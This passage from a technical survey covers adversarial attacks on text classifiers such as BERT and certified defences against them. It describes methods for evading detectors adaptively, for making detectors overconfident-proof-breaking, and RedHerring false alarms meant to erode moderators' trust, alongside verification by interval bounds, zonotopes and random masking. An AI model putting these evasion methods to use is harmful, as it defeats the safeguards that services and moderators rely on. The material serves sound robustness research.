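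Conversely, given a classifier that is robust to five swaps, a defender can build a detector that is robust to ten by rejecting any text that has a differently classified neighbour within five swaps. If an altered text differs from the original in ten positions, some text lies halfway, five swaps from each. The classifier gives this halfway text the correct class. If it gives the altered text a different class, the two texts disagree within five swaps, so the detector rejects the altered text. This method lowers clean accuracy, because the detector also rejects unaltered texts on which the classifier is not robust.

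Real attacks restrict the swaps to synonym lists, and the distance these lists define may not be a metric. Li and colleagues define a separate set of synonyms for each word, chosen by the attacker, and do not require the sets to be symmetric. The list for "riveting" may include "gripping", while the list for "gripping" includes "tight" but not "riveting". If an attacker changes "riveting" to "gripping", a search that follows the lists cannot get back to the original, but it can reach "tight", which the attacker could not substitute for "riveting". The detector's guarantee does not cover the text containing "tight", so the class assigned to that text may be wrong.

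A defender can repair this by making every synonym link work in both directions and counting the steps between words. The detector must then withstand two-step changes such as "riveting" to "tight", which is a stronger assumption. The problem disappears if the synonyms form closed clusters, in which every word lists all the others. In that case, if the attacker may change every word, the classifier is robust over the full distance rather than half of it, because it can search the whole perturbation set, where every text the detector accepts has the correct class.

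Misspellings are simpler because the number of single-character edits between two strings is a metric. A detector robust to four edits therefore yields a classifier robust to two.

### Fourteen image detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors for images, where the distance measures changes in pixel values. Many of the papers reported error rates instead of the robust risk, so he estimated a lower bound on robust accuracy by starting from 100% and subtracting the ordinary classification error, the share of missed attacks and the false positive rate.

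For example, Raghuram and colleagues published a detector in 2021 and tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. Its three error rates were 5%, 19% and 20%, which gives a robust accuracy of at least 56% at distance 4. By the theorem, there is a classifier with the same robust accuracy at distance 2, where the best classifier Tramèr knew of achieved 10%. A 2019 detector by Miller and colleagues implied a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance where the best known result was 30%.

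In 12 of the 14 cases, the implied classifier was far more robust than the best one known at the time, although none of the papers claimed a breakthrough in classification. Tramèr attributed this mainly to weak testing. Most of the papers showed that a detector caught particular attacks and concluded that it would catch all attacks. Other researchers later broke several of these detectors with stronger attacks.

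Certified detectors, whose robustness figures are proved, fit the theorem closely. One classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% for changes of up to 4/255 in each pixel value. A certified detector reached 37% for changes of up to 8/255, almost exactly what we would expect from the theorem's factor of two.

### What the theorem leaves open

The classifier in the proof is usually impractical. With four synonyms for each word, a 200-word review has about 2.6 trillion versions with at most five words swapped. Searching them at a thousand texts a second could take 83 years. So the theorem does not rule out a fast, robust detector even if no fast, robust classifier exists.

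Tramèr replies that a lack of data, rather than computing power, seems to hold robust classifiers back. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images but does much worse on new ones. His construction uses the already trained detector and needs no extra data, so the resulting classifier would still be a surprising advance. This argument rests on experience rather than proof, and researchers have constructed artificial tasks on which robust classification does require infeasible amounts of computing.

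The objection mostly doesn't apply to very short texts. A ten-word review with four synonyms per word has 320,249 versions within five swaps, which a computer could check in about five minutes at the same speed. Anyone who claims to have a robust detector for such texts could build the classifier and test it.

Another objection is that the developers of many text detectors do not claim to meet the theorem's premise. WDR, for instance, learns from examples of known attacks. If most of the altered texts a website receives come from public attack tools, a filter that catches 98% of their output is useful, and the theorem gives no reason to doubt that figure. Tramèr treated results on particular attacks as estimates of the worst case, which is fair only if the detector's developers present them that way. Some papers fall in between. Tuck and Verma describe GPS as needing no knowledge of specific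 attacks, but they trained and tested it on the successful output of three known attacks.

The theorem also assumes that the attacker makes limited changes to a genuine input, and it ignores limits on computing power. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, study attackers who may submit any input but have limited computing power, and note that Tramèr's reduction does not apply in that setting. The equivalence can also fail for models that generate text. For some generative tasks, according to *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), detecting adversarial inputs is strictly harder than using extra computation to correct the model's outputs.

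### Fixed and adaptive attacks

In a fixed test, the tester attacks the classifier alone, saves the texts that fooled it, and counts how many of them the detector flags. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence, so it looks for texts that fool the classifier and also pass the detector. Only an adaptive test gives evidence about the worst case, and only if the attack is strong.

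A detector's accuracy can fall sharply when the attacker knows about it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten image detectors against attackers who were unaware of the detector, knew its design, or had all its parameters. One detector caught 98.5% of attacks on images of handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of it. An attacker with its parameters succeeded every time, and had to change the images only about 10% more than without the detector. Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten detectors, although two made attacks noticeably harder on simple images.

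Text detectors have not failed so completely in tests so far, but the attacks have also been milder. In *Distinguishing Non-natural from Natural Adversarial Samples for More Robust Pre-trained Language Model*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022) trained a detector on altered texts. On IMDB film reviews, where the BERT classifier had a clean accuracy of 92.4%, the detector caught 83.6% of finished TextFooler attacks at a false positive rate of 2.6%. Tramèr's estimate would put the whole system's robust accuracy at 100 − 7.6 − 16.4 − 2.6 = 73.4% at least.

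Wang and colleagues then made TextFooler reject any candidate that the detector would flag. The attack still succeeded on 40.4% of the reviews that BERT had classified correctly, so robust accuracy was at most 55%. The estimate from the fixed test was therefore much too high. The detector still helped, since TextFooler succeeded 86.6% of the time without it. An attack designed around this particular detector might do better than TextFooler with an added filter.

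An attacker can also weaken many detectors without knowing which one is in use. Ordinary attacks stop just after the text crosses the boundary between classes. *ADDMU* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2022) continued the attacks until the classifier was confident in its wrong answer. On the short reviews of SST-2, RDE's detection rate for TextFooler attacks fell from 62.9% to 31.9% at a 10% false positive rate. FGWS, which starts from rare words, fell only from 62.9% to 61.8%. Averaged over three attacks, people rated the new texts 3.90 out of 5 for preserving the original meaning, compared with 3.96 for those from ordinary attacks.

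Yin and colleagues seem too harsh when they describe detectors such as RDE as worse than random guessing on these texts. A random detector would catch only 10% of them at that false positive rate, and RDE's AUC fell only from 86.5% to 81.5%.

Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), who developed RDE, had tried a similar attack in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. It lowered RDE's AUC against TextFooler on IMDB by 3.0 points with a BERT classifier and 5.7 with RoBERTa. They recovered some of the loss by briefly retraining the classifier on 80 attacks that RDE had already caught. They acknowledged that an attacker with full access to the model could easily evade RDE. When they approximated such an attacker, the resulting texts had more grammatical errors and changed the original meaning more, so a person or a different kind of detector might notice them.

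### False alarms on purpose

An attacker may also want the detector to raise an alarm. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) considers a website where a classifier screens posts, a detector checks them for tampering, and a human moderator reviews what the detector flags. The attack makes the detector flag posts that the classifier still labels correctly. Moderators who see enough of these may stop trusting the detector, and the site may switch it off.

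Rusert tested WDR, FGWS and UAPAD on four datasets, with three classifiers for each. Detection accuracy here is the share of texts that the detector leaves unflagged. Its average fall across the classifiers ranged from 20 points for WDR on IMDB to 71 points for FGWS on IMDB, where the share of reviews flagged rose from about 11% to 82%. The classifiers' accuracy stayed the same or rose. Short texts were more vulnerable, with average falls of over 50 points on two sets of short film reviews, compared with about 40 or less on AG News and IMDB.

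The detectors were technically right, because someone had altered the texts. Tramèr's definition would also count these alarms as successes, since it allows a robust system to reject any altered version. Even a detector that met his definition perfectly could therefore be open to this attack.

Three people also judged whether texts were attacks, after seeing the classifier's and detector's labels. Their majority verdict agreed with the detector on 87% of unaltered texts, 67% of ordinary PWWS attacks and 41% of RedHerring texts. The exact figures are uncertain because the study used only 40 texts of each kind and the three people often disagreed, but the drop in trust in the detector is large.

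Rusert proposes ignoring a detector's alarm when the classifier's confidence is above a threshold. With a threshold of about 0.9, FGWS's accuracy on RedHerring texts from AG News rose from 34.9% to 82.6%, while its detection of PWWS attacks fell from 96.8% to 88.9%. The gain is worth the loss against ordinary attacks, which tend to leave the classifier unsure. But the AG News attacks by Yin and colleagues continued until the classifier was at least 90% confident in the wrong class, so this defence would dismiss practically every alarm they set off. Retraining WDR on RedHerring texts helped much less, adding 5 to 9 points to accuracies that had fallen to 11% or lower.

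### 98 true alarms and 9,990 false ones

Even without a clever attacker, a detector with excellent test results can produce mostly false alarms. Test sets usually contain about as many altered texts as clean ones, whereas attacks on a real service may be rare. Suppose a service receives 100,000 texts, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector catches 98% of attacks at a false positive rate of 10%. These rates are realistic, since Yoo and colleagues report that RDE caught 98.2% of TF-adj attacks on AG News at the same false positive rate. The detector would correctly flag 98 attacks but also flag 9,990 clean texts.

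The detector catches 98 of the 100 attacks but also flags 9,990 of the 99,900 clean texts, so fewer than 1% of its 10,088 alarms are real. On a balanced test set, about 91% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

In general, if a share p of the texts are attacks, t is the share of attacks caught and f is the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

When p is small, the false positive rate matters far more than the last few points of detection:

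| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98 | 9,990 | 1.0% |
| 1% | 98 | 999 | 8.9% |
| 0.1% | 98 | about 100 | 49.5% |

The table overstates how many attacks are caught at stricter thresholds, because it keeps detection at 98% when in practice a stricter threshold misses more attacks. Under the same assumptions, the detector by Wang and colleagues, which has a 2.6% false positive rate on IMDB, would produce about 84 true alarms and 2,597 false ones, so about 3% of its alarms would be real.

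Papers in this field often report results at a 10% false positive rate. Yoo and colleagues used that rate, but say that the right threshold depends on the application and that the standard should become stricter. The rate is less of a problem for a service under heavy attack. If 10,000 of 100,000 texts were attacks, the same detector would produce 9,800 true alarms and 9,000 false ones.

### After the alarm

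The simplest way for the service to handle the 10,088 flagged texts is to reject them all, which stops 98 attacks but also blocks 9,990 genuine texts.

How much it matters that a detector flags genuine texts depends on its purpose. Yoo and colleagues argue for discarding flagged texts when a company analyses reviews to learn what customers think, because a fake review, even if correctly labelled, is not evidence of what real customers think. Losing a tenth of the genuine reviews might be acceptable there if the losses are spread evenly, but the results will be skewed if the losses fall mostly on people who write in dialect. If a spam filter or discussion site rejects flagged texts, it blocks legitimate messages from thousands of users.

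Having a person review the flagged texts protects those users but takes time. At 30 seconds each, the 10,088 texts would take 84 hours to read, or about 51 minutes for every attack found. An attack like RedHerring would increase the number of flagged texts, and moderators who find a real attack only once in a hundred alarms may begin to approve texts without checking them carefully.

The third option is to correct flagged texts automatically and classify them again. A false alarm then leads to extra computing instead of a lost message or work for a moderator, but a bad correction can change the class of a text that needed none.

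## Verification by bounding every layer of the network

To prove that no permitted change can alter a classifier's answer, a verifier calculates bounds on the network's output for any text in the perturbation set. These bounds are often too loose to prove anything, and most research in this area tries to tighten them.

### What a certificate states

Suppose a classifier assigns text x to class y, and s_c(x) is its score for class c. A certificate for x states that

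s_y(x′) > s_c(x′) for every text x′ in B(x) and every class c other than y.

A certificate applies to one text, one perturbation set and one model. If engineers retrain the model, even briefly, they have to compute the certificates again. A certificate for a review containing "riveting" doesn't carry over to the same review with "gripping", because "gripping" has its own list of synonyms.

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, set y to the known correct class, so their certificates also prove that the answer is right.

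A service that receives new reviews can't do this, and it doesn't know whether someone has already altered a text. A certificate for the received text is still useful if every synonym link works in both directions. The certificate then also covers the original text, so the classifier would have given the original the same answer.

To issue a certificate, a verifier needs the smallest margin between s_y and any other score over the whole set. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, note that computing this margin exactly is NP-hard even for simple networks, so no known method is fast in every case. Practical verifiers instead compute a lower bound on the margin and certify the text if the bound is positive.

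### Interval bounds on a small network

Interval bound propagation replaces every number in the network with a lower and an upper limit. Take a one-word review, "riveting", with two permitted substitutes, and a toy network whose embeddings have only two numbers, x₁ and x₂:

| Word | x₁ | x₂ | Score for positive | Score for negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| riveting | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| gripping | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
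| absorbing | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |

The network's middle layer computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁ + 1), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The score for positive is h₁, and the score for negative is h₂ + 0.5. All three words come out positive. A verifier that uses intervals tries to prove this without running the words one by one:

1. It draws the smallest box that contains all three embeddings, as Jia and colleagues do for every word of a text. Here x₁ lies in [2, 3] and x₂ in [1, 2].
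2. It passes the limits through the linear step. For an upper limit, it uses the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight, and does the reverse for a lower limit. So x₁ + x₂ − 2 lies in [1, 3], and x₂ − x₁ + 1 lies in [−1, 1].
3. It applies ReLU to both ends of each interval, which is valid because ReLU never falls as its input rises. This gives [1, 3] for h₁ and [0, 1] for h₂.
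4. It computes the limits of the scores, which are [1, 3] for positive and [0.5, 1.5] for negative.
5. It compares the worst cases. The lowest positive score minus the highest negative score is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so there is no certificate.

The proof fails even though the network is robust. The limit of 1 comes from the corner (2, 1) of the box. This corner combines the first number of "gripping" with the second number of "riveting" and does not correspond to any word. The limit of 1.5 comes from a different corner, (2, 2).

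The verifier succeeds on this example if it runs each word through the middle layer before drawing the box. Then h₁ takes the values 2, 2 and 3, and h₂ takes the values 0, 1 and 0. The lowest positive score is now 2 and the worst-case margin is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the verifier certifies the review. Jia and colleagues likewise put a trainable layer between the pretrained word embeddings and the rest of the network, and draw the boxes after it. When they left this layer out or drew the boxes before it, no network they trained exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on their development set.

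### Limiting the number of swaps

A box around each word allows the attacker to change every word at once, so it covers far too many texts when the attacker may change at most δ words. Huang and colleagues instead enclose the permitted texts in a simplex, the set of all weighted averages of its corner points.

Let x₀ be the list of embeddings for the original text, and let d be the shift that one swap causes. The corners are x₀ and the point x₀ + δd for every single swap. These corners also cover combined swaps. For example, with δ = 2, a text with two swaps is at x₀ + d₁ + d₂, halfway between the corners x₀ + 2d₁ and x₀ + 2d₂.

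The ten-word film review with four synonyms per word has 40 possible single swaps, so its simplex has 41 corners, while allowing up to three swaps gives 8,441 texts. The verifier passes the 41 corners through the first layer, takes the lowest and highest value of each of the layer's outputs, and continues with ordinary intervals. After the first layer, this takes about as much computation as two runs of the classifier, whatever the value of δ. However, a larger δ stretches the corners further and encloses more points that match no text, so the limits are looser.

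### Subtracting a number from itself

Intervals lose information about how numbers depend on each other. If x lies in [0, 1], then x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two copies of x as unrelated and computes [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1]. The same loss happens inside a network whenever two numbers depend on the same word and a later layer combines them.

The error can multiply with depth. For example, if a layer turns x and y into x + y and x − y, two such layers in a row produce 2x and 2y. When x and y both lie in [0, 1], the results lie in [0, 2], but bounding each layer with intervals gives [−1, 3], which is twice as wide. Each further pair of layers doubles this ratio, so after twelve layers the intervals are 64 times as wide as the true ranges.

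### Training against the bounds

One remedy is to train the network so that its intervals stay narrow. Jia and colleagues minimise the sum

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × worst-case loss,

where κ sets the balance and the worst-case loss is an upper limit on the error over all permitted texts. They start with tiny boxes and expand them to full size during training. Using full-size boxes from the start lowered certified accuracy by five percentage points.

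They tested this on IMDB film reviews and on SNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On SNLI the attacker could change only the second sentence. The table covers a convolutional network, which processes short runs of neighbouring words, and a bag-of-words network, which ignores word order. The attack evolves a population of altered texts over 40 rounds.

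| Task and network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | ordinary | 89% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| IMDB, convolutional | against the bounds | 81% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| SNLI, bag of words | ordinary | 83% | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| SNLI, bag of words | against the bounds | 79% | 75.0% | 72.7% |

For the networks trained against the bounds, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy are nearly equal, so few texts withstand the attack without being certified. Adding randomly altered copies to the training data helped much less on IMDB, raising accuracy under attack to 35.2% and certified accuracy to only 0.3%.

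Training with these bounds lowers clean accuracy by eight points on IMDB and four on SNLI. The convolutional network reached only 86% accuracy on its training reviews, and making it deeper or wider did not help, so the bounds themselves seem to limit its accuracy. Training also took two to four times as long as usual. Computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while attacking the same reviews took over three hours.

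### Adversarial training under exhaustive checking

Huang and colleagues used a similar training method and compared it with adversarial training on altered texts. They limited the number of changes so that a computer could check every permitted version of each test text, which gives the true robust accuracy. Their attack was HotFlip, a white-box method that swaps characters or words.

| Permitted changes | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under HotFlip | Accuracy over all versions |
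|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, 3 misspellings | adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| SST-2, 3 misspellings | against the bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| SST-2, 3 synonyms | adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| SST-2, 3 synonyms | against the bounds | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| AG News, 2 misspellings | adversarial | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% |
| AG News, 2 misspellings | against the bounds | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

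In the first row, adversarial training looked as good as training against the bounds until the exhaustive check found errors that HotFlip had missed, some from changes as small as misspelling "seen" as "sern". Accuracy fell sharply only for misspellings in short film reviews, where a sentence could have up to 1.4 million versions. With synonyms, where a sentence could have at most 5,136 versions, adversarial training lost about two points and kept a higher clean accuracy. A stronger attack than HotFlip might also have exposed the weakness without exhaustive checking. These results give little reason to distrust adversarial training for word substitution, at least with three swaps or fewer.

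All of these networks are shallow. Huang and colleagues warn that the bounds will probably loosen with more layers, and they did not test self-attention.

### Self-attention and softmax

BERT is a Transformer, a type of network built around self-attention. For every word, self-attention computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The attention score between two words is the dot product of one word's query and the other's key, found by multiplying the lists number by number and adding the results. The softmax function turns each word's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The word's new embedding is the weighted average of all the words' values.

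Each step of self-attention is hard to bound tightly with intervals. The dot product multiplies two uncertain numbers, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies an uncertain number by a fixed weight. Softmax weights add up to 1, but interval arithmetic doesn't enforce this. If a text has two words with attention scores between 0 and 1, either weight can be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.73. When both values are exactly 10, their weighted average is always 10, but interval arithmetic lets both weights be low or high together and gives [5.4, 14.6]. Self-attention also mixes the words, so a change to one word affects every position from the second layer onwards.

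Shi and colleagues let the embedding of one word move a distance of up to ε and looked for the largest ε, called the certified radius, at which the verifier could still prove that the answer stays the same. With interval bounds, the average radius on Yelp reviews fell from 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ for a one-layer Transformer to 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for two layers and 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for three, which is too small to be useful in practice.

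Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, likewise concluded from their tests that interval bounds do not suit Transformers. Their defence, CISS, uses intervals only for a shallow first stage and obtains its certificates by adding random noise. Sun and Ruan (2023), in *TextVerifier*, also describe interval bounds as too loose to extend easily to BERT.

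### Linear bounds for Transformers

Shi and colleagues replaced the fixed limits that interval propagation puts on a number, such as 0 and 1, with linear functions of the input, such as 2x + 1 and 2x + 3. Here x is part of the embedding that the attacker can change. Shared terms can then cancel, so x − x comes out as exactly 0.

Any step that isn't linear needs a linear function below it and another above it. If x lies in [−1, 1], for example, ReLU(x) is at least 0 and at most 0.5x + 0.5. For a product xy, suppose x lies between l_x and u_x, and y between l_y and u_y. Both x − l_x and y − l_y are at least zero, so their product is too. Multiplying out gives

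xy ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y.

The same argument with x − l_x and u_y − y gives

xy ≤ u_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·u_y.

The verifier handles softmax by bounding its exponentials, its division and the final multiplication in turn. At the end, it has a linear function a·x + b that the margin cannot fall below. Within a distance ε of the original embedding x₀, the lowest value of this function is

a·x₀ + b − ε‖a‖,

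where ‖a‖ is the length of a. If a·x₀ + b is 1.2 and ‖a‖ is 4, the margin at ε = 0.25 is at least 0.2, and the text has a certificate for that radius.

The tightest way to build this function is to start from the final scores and substitute backwards, layer by layer. Self-attention makes this slow, because every position depends on every other. Shi's group therefore worked forwards through the self-attention layers and backwards through the rest. On a reduced model for Yelp, the combined method took 26 seconds, compared with 140 for the fully backward method, and gave practically the same radius.

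For their main experiments, they trained Transformers from scratch, with one to three layers and four attention heads. The table gives average radii for 10 correctly classified texts of up to 32 words from each dataset. The last column gives the distance to the nearest real word that changes the answer, so a valid certified radius must be smaller.

| Dataset | Layers | Certified radius, intervals | Certified radius, linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the answer |
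|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp | 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp | 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST-2 | 1 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST-2 | 2 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST-2 | 3 | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.173 | 0.590 |

Linear bounds are a large improvement, but they also loosen with depth. On Yelp, the certified radius shrank to about a seventh between one layer and three, while the distance to the nearest harmful word hardly changed. This suggests the bounds got worse rather than the models. Perturbing two words instead of one roughly halved the radius. Shi and colleagues left out BERT because they considered it too hard to verify tightly. They also simplified the normalisation step in their own models to make the proofs easier.

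### Zonotopes

A zonotope tracks shared causes differently. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes it as the set of points reachable from a centre by moving along several fixed directions, each scaled by an amount between −1 and 1. For example, a number x in [0, 1] becomes 0.5 + 0.5e, where e ranges from −1 to 1. If y is 0.5 − 0.5e, with the same e, then x + y is exactly 1, whereas intervals would give [0, 2].

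Linear layers introduce no error, because the verifier can apply the weights to the centre and to each direction. The layers that turn x and y into x + y and x − y therefore add no error at any depth. An activation such as ReLU does introduce error. If its input is e, the verifier can enclose the output in 0.25 + 0.5e + 0.25e′, where e′ is a new independent amount that covers the error. This enclosure includes values from −0.5 to 1, although the true output is never negative.

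*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) adapted zonotopes to the dot products and softmax of self-attention. Its verifier, DeepT, certified average radii 28 times larger than the best earlier method did. DeepT was also the first to certify Transformers on long texts in which every word could be replaced by any of its synonyms. For the texts it certified, checking every combination of synonyms would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

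Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) assess zonotopes less favorably in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, saying that they are faster than Shi's backward method but do not produce better certificates. This may be compatible with the 28-fold gain if that gain is over the faster, looser version of Shi's method.

Zonotopes also become less effective with depth. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) used a related kind of set to certify findings about the internal workings of a four-layer Transformer. When the sets passed through the layers in sequence, the share of findings certified fell to 12.5% at the third layer and to zero at the fourth, even for very small changes. Approximating all the earlier layers in one step avoided this drop. However, that method estimates the approximation error from 30 sampled points, which could miss the largest error,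 so it offers weaker assurance than a full proof.

### Six layers and TinyBERT

Two groups improved Shi's bounds in 2026 by choosing better linear functions to bound products. If x and y both lie in [0, 1], Shi's lower bound for xy is 0, but x + y − 1 is also a valid lower bound. The second bound is much closer when x and y are both 0.9 (0.8 for a product of 0.81), but worse when they are both 0.1 (−0.8 for a product of 0.01). Any weighted average of the two is also valid, so the verifier can adjust the weights step by step, as in training a network, until the worst-case margin becomes positive or time runs out.

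Huang, Wei and colleagues tested this on models with up to three layers. With three layers, the average certified radius rose modestly, from 0.130 to 0.142 on Yelp and from 0.271 to 0.279 on SST-2. But checking one radius took up to 100 seconds, compared with 21 for the older bounds, and finding the largest radius required about 15 such checks.

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) tested models with up to six layers and found that the advantage grows with depth. It also verified TinyBERT, a compact four-layer version of BERT. The radii were up to 3.6 times those of Shi's method on the six-layer models and up to about 2.7 times on TinyBERT. The table gives the average time to find the largest radius on SST-2 when one word can move, using two graphics cards.

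| Model | Shi's bounds | Optimised weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 s | 5.8 s |
| 3 layers | 1.05 s | 101.7 s |
| 6 layers | 11.4 s | 973.5 s |
| TinyBERT | 4.3 s | 281.1 s |

At 973.5 seconds per word, testing each word of a 20-word sentence separately would take more than five hours, and the results wouldn't cover changes to two words at once. A simpler version that picks one of the two bounds by a fixed rule took 12.6 seconds on the six-layer model. Its radii were up to 1.8 times those of Shi's method, though it sometimes did worse.

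Tighter bounds on softmax could help further. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) reports that they allow more inputs to be verified, and Huang, Wei and colleagues suggest combining them with their own method. But neither group verified a full-size BERT, and Liu and colleagues still describe Transformer verification as being at a very early stage.

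### Points in embedding space and real words

A certified radius applies to embeddings, but an attacker has to send words, and most points near the embedding of "riveting" do not correspond to any word. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues raised this problem in *NLP Verification* (2025). Liu and colleagues accept that it applies to their own work, since a ball around a word's embedding may contain few meaningful alternatives.

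Shi's group found an average certified radius of 0.072 for the three-layer Yelp model, while the nearest word that changed the answer was about 15 times further away. If no other word lies within 0.072 of the original, the certificate is valid but doesn't cover any word substitution. The radius is still useful for comparing verifiers, since a larger radius on the same model means tighter bounds.

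Casadio and colleagues favour regions built around meaningful alternatives, such as a box that encloses them. The boxes of Jia's group and the simplex of Huang's 2019 group already work this way. They start from a list of permitted words or misspellings, so their certificates always cover those changes. But the region has to stretch as far as the most distant synonym, which takes in many points that match no text, and each of these makes the proof harder. Embeddings that place synonyms close together reduce this problem, and using them let Huang and colleagues verify up to 33.2% more examples on an ordinarily trained network.

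Sun and Ruan's TextVerifier avoids embedding space by running the classifier on every text with one word swapped, then two, and so on until it finds an error. If it stops early, its guarantee still holds up to the number of swaps it has fully checked, though only for the words it tests, because it skips those classed as meaningless. It needs only the classifier's outputs, so the network's depth doesn't loosen the result.

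The limit is again the number of texts to check. For a 200-word review with four synonyms per word, at a thousand texts a second, checking every two-swap text takes just over five minutes, and checking every three-swap text takes about 23 hours.

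## Verification by random masking, deletion and substitution

Layer-by-layer bounds loosen as a network gets deeper, and checking every permitted text soon takes too long. Randomized smoothing avoids both problems by certifying a different classifier, built from the ordinary model. It makes many randomly altered copies of a text, for example by hiding most of the words, runs the ordinary model on each copy and returns the class with the most votes. Researchers call the ordinary model the base classifier and the whole voting system, which the certificate covers, the smoothed classifier.

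The proof uses only the model's votes, not its depth, weights or gradients, so it works for BERT and even for models that a company offers only over the internet. Suppose an attacker changes one word of a 100-word text, and each copy shows only ten of the words. Nine copies out of ten hide the changed word. These are identical to copies of the original text with the same words hidden, so the model has to give them the same class. Only the remaining tenth of the votes can change, however the model classifies those copies.

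### Masking most of the words

RanMASK, which Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) describe in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, replaces words with [MASK], the token that marks missing words in BERT's pretraining. The base classifier also trains on masked texts, so it learns to classify incomplete text.

Let the text have h words, of which each copy keeps k, and let p be the share of all possible copies that the base classifier assigns to the winning class. An attacker then changes d words. A copy avoids all of them only if its k words come from the other h − d, so the chance that a copy contains at least one changed word is

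D = 1 − C(h−d, k) / C(h, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The certificate follows in three steps:

1. Mask the same positions in the original and the altered text. With probability 1 − D the two copies are identical and get the same vote.
2. Assume the worst about the rest, namely that every copy with a changed word voted for the winning class before the attack and votes for a rival afterwards. The winning class then loses a share D of the votes.
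3. Its share after the attack is therefore at least p − D. If this is more than half, no rival can win.

So the answer is certain to stay the same if p > 0.5 + D. For a text of 100 words with ten kept, the requirement rises quickly:

| Changed words | D | Share of votes required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.273 | 0.773 |
| 5 | 0.416 | 0.916 |
| 6 | 0.478 | 0.978 |
| 7 | 0.533 | impossible |

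With seven changed words, more than half of the copies contain at least one of them, so the proof fails even if the model gives every copy of the original the same label.

The certificate doesn't depend on what the attacker puts in place of a word, so it covers misspellings as well as synonyms, and the defender doesn't need to know the attacker's synonym list. Zeng and colleagues consider this the method's main advantage, because attackers choose their own substitutes. *RobustMask* (2025) applies the same idea to models that rank documents.

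Keeping fewer words lowers D but gives the model less to read. If each copy of the ten-word film review that ends "utterly riveting" keeps three words, certifying one change requires a share above 0.8, and certifying two is impossible. If each copy keeps one word, four changes can be certified, but only with a share above 0.9, so the model would have to classify all ten one-word copies as positive, including those that show only "familiar" or "story".

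News items tolerate masking much better. *MaskPure* (2024) gives these figures for RanMASK on AG News, where the last column is the largest number of changes for which more than half of the texts are both correct and certified:

| Words masked | Accuracy | Median certified changes |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 |

On the short film reviews of SST-2, the median was two.

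### An estimate inside the proof

These medians are based on a more lenient rule than p > 0.5 + D. Zeng and colleagues point out that an attack can only take away votes that the winning class already had. They therefore require p > 0.5 + βD, where β is the share of votes for the winning class among copies that contain at least one attacked position.

The theorem is correct, but β depends on which words the attacker picks. In an earlier version of the paper, Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021) estimate β by choosing positions at random and averaging the results. *MaskPure* uses p in place of β, which lowers the share required for five changes in the 100-word text from 0.916 to 0.857.

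Attackers target words like "riveting" rather than random positions, and copies that show such a word probably vote positive more often than copies that hide it. Suppose p is 0.87, so the lenient rule issues a certificate for five changes. If every copy that contains an attacked word votes correctly, those copies cast 0.416 of all votes. An attacker who flips those votes leaves the right class with 0.454, which is less than half, so the right class can lose.

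Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi avoided this problem by setting β to 1 when they developed the method for images in 2020. The problem may make the published medians slightly too high. For an AG News item of median length (44 words, with four kept), five changes require a share of 0.894 under the strict rule and 0.825 under the lenient one.

### The price of sampling

A 100-word text has about 17 trillion possible copies that keep ten words, so nobody can compute p exactly. The verifier instead samples copies at random and computes a lower bound on p that holds with a chosen confidence.

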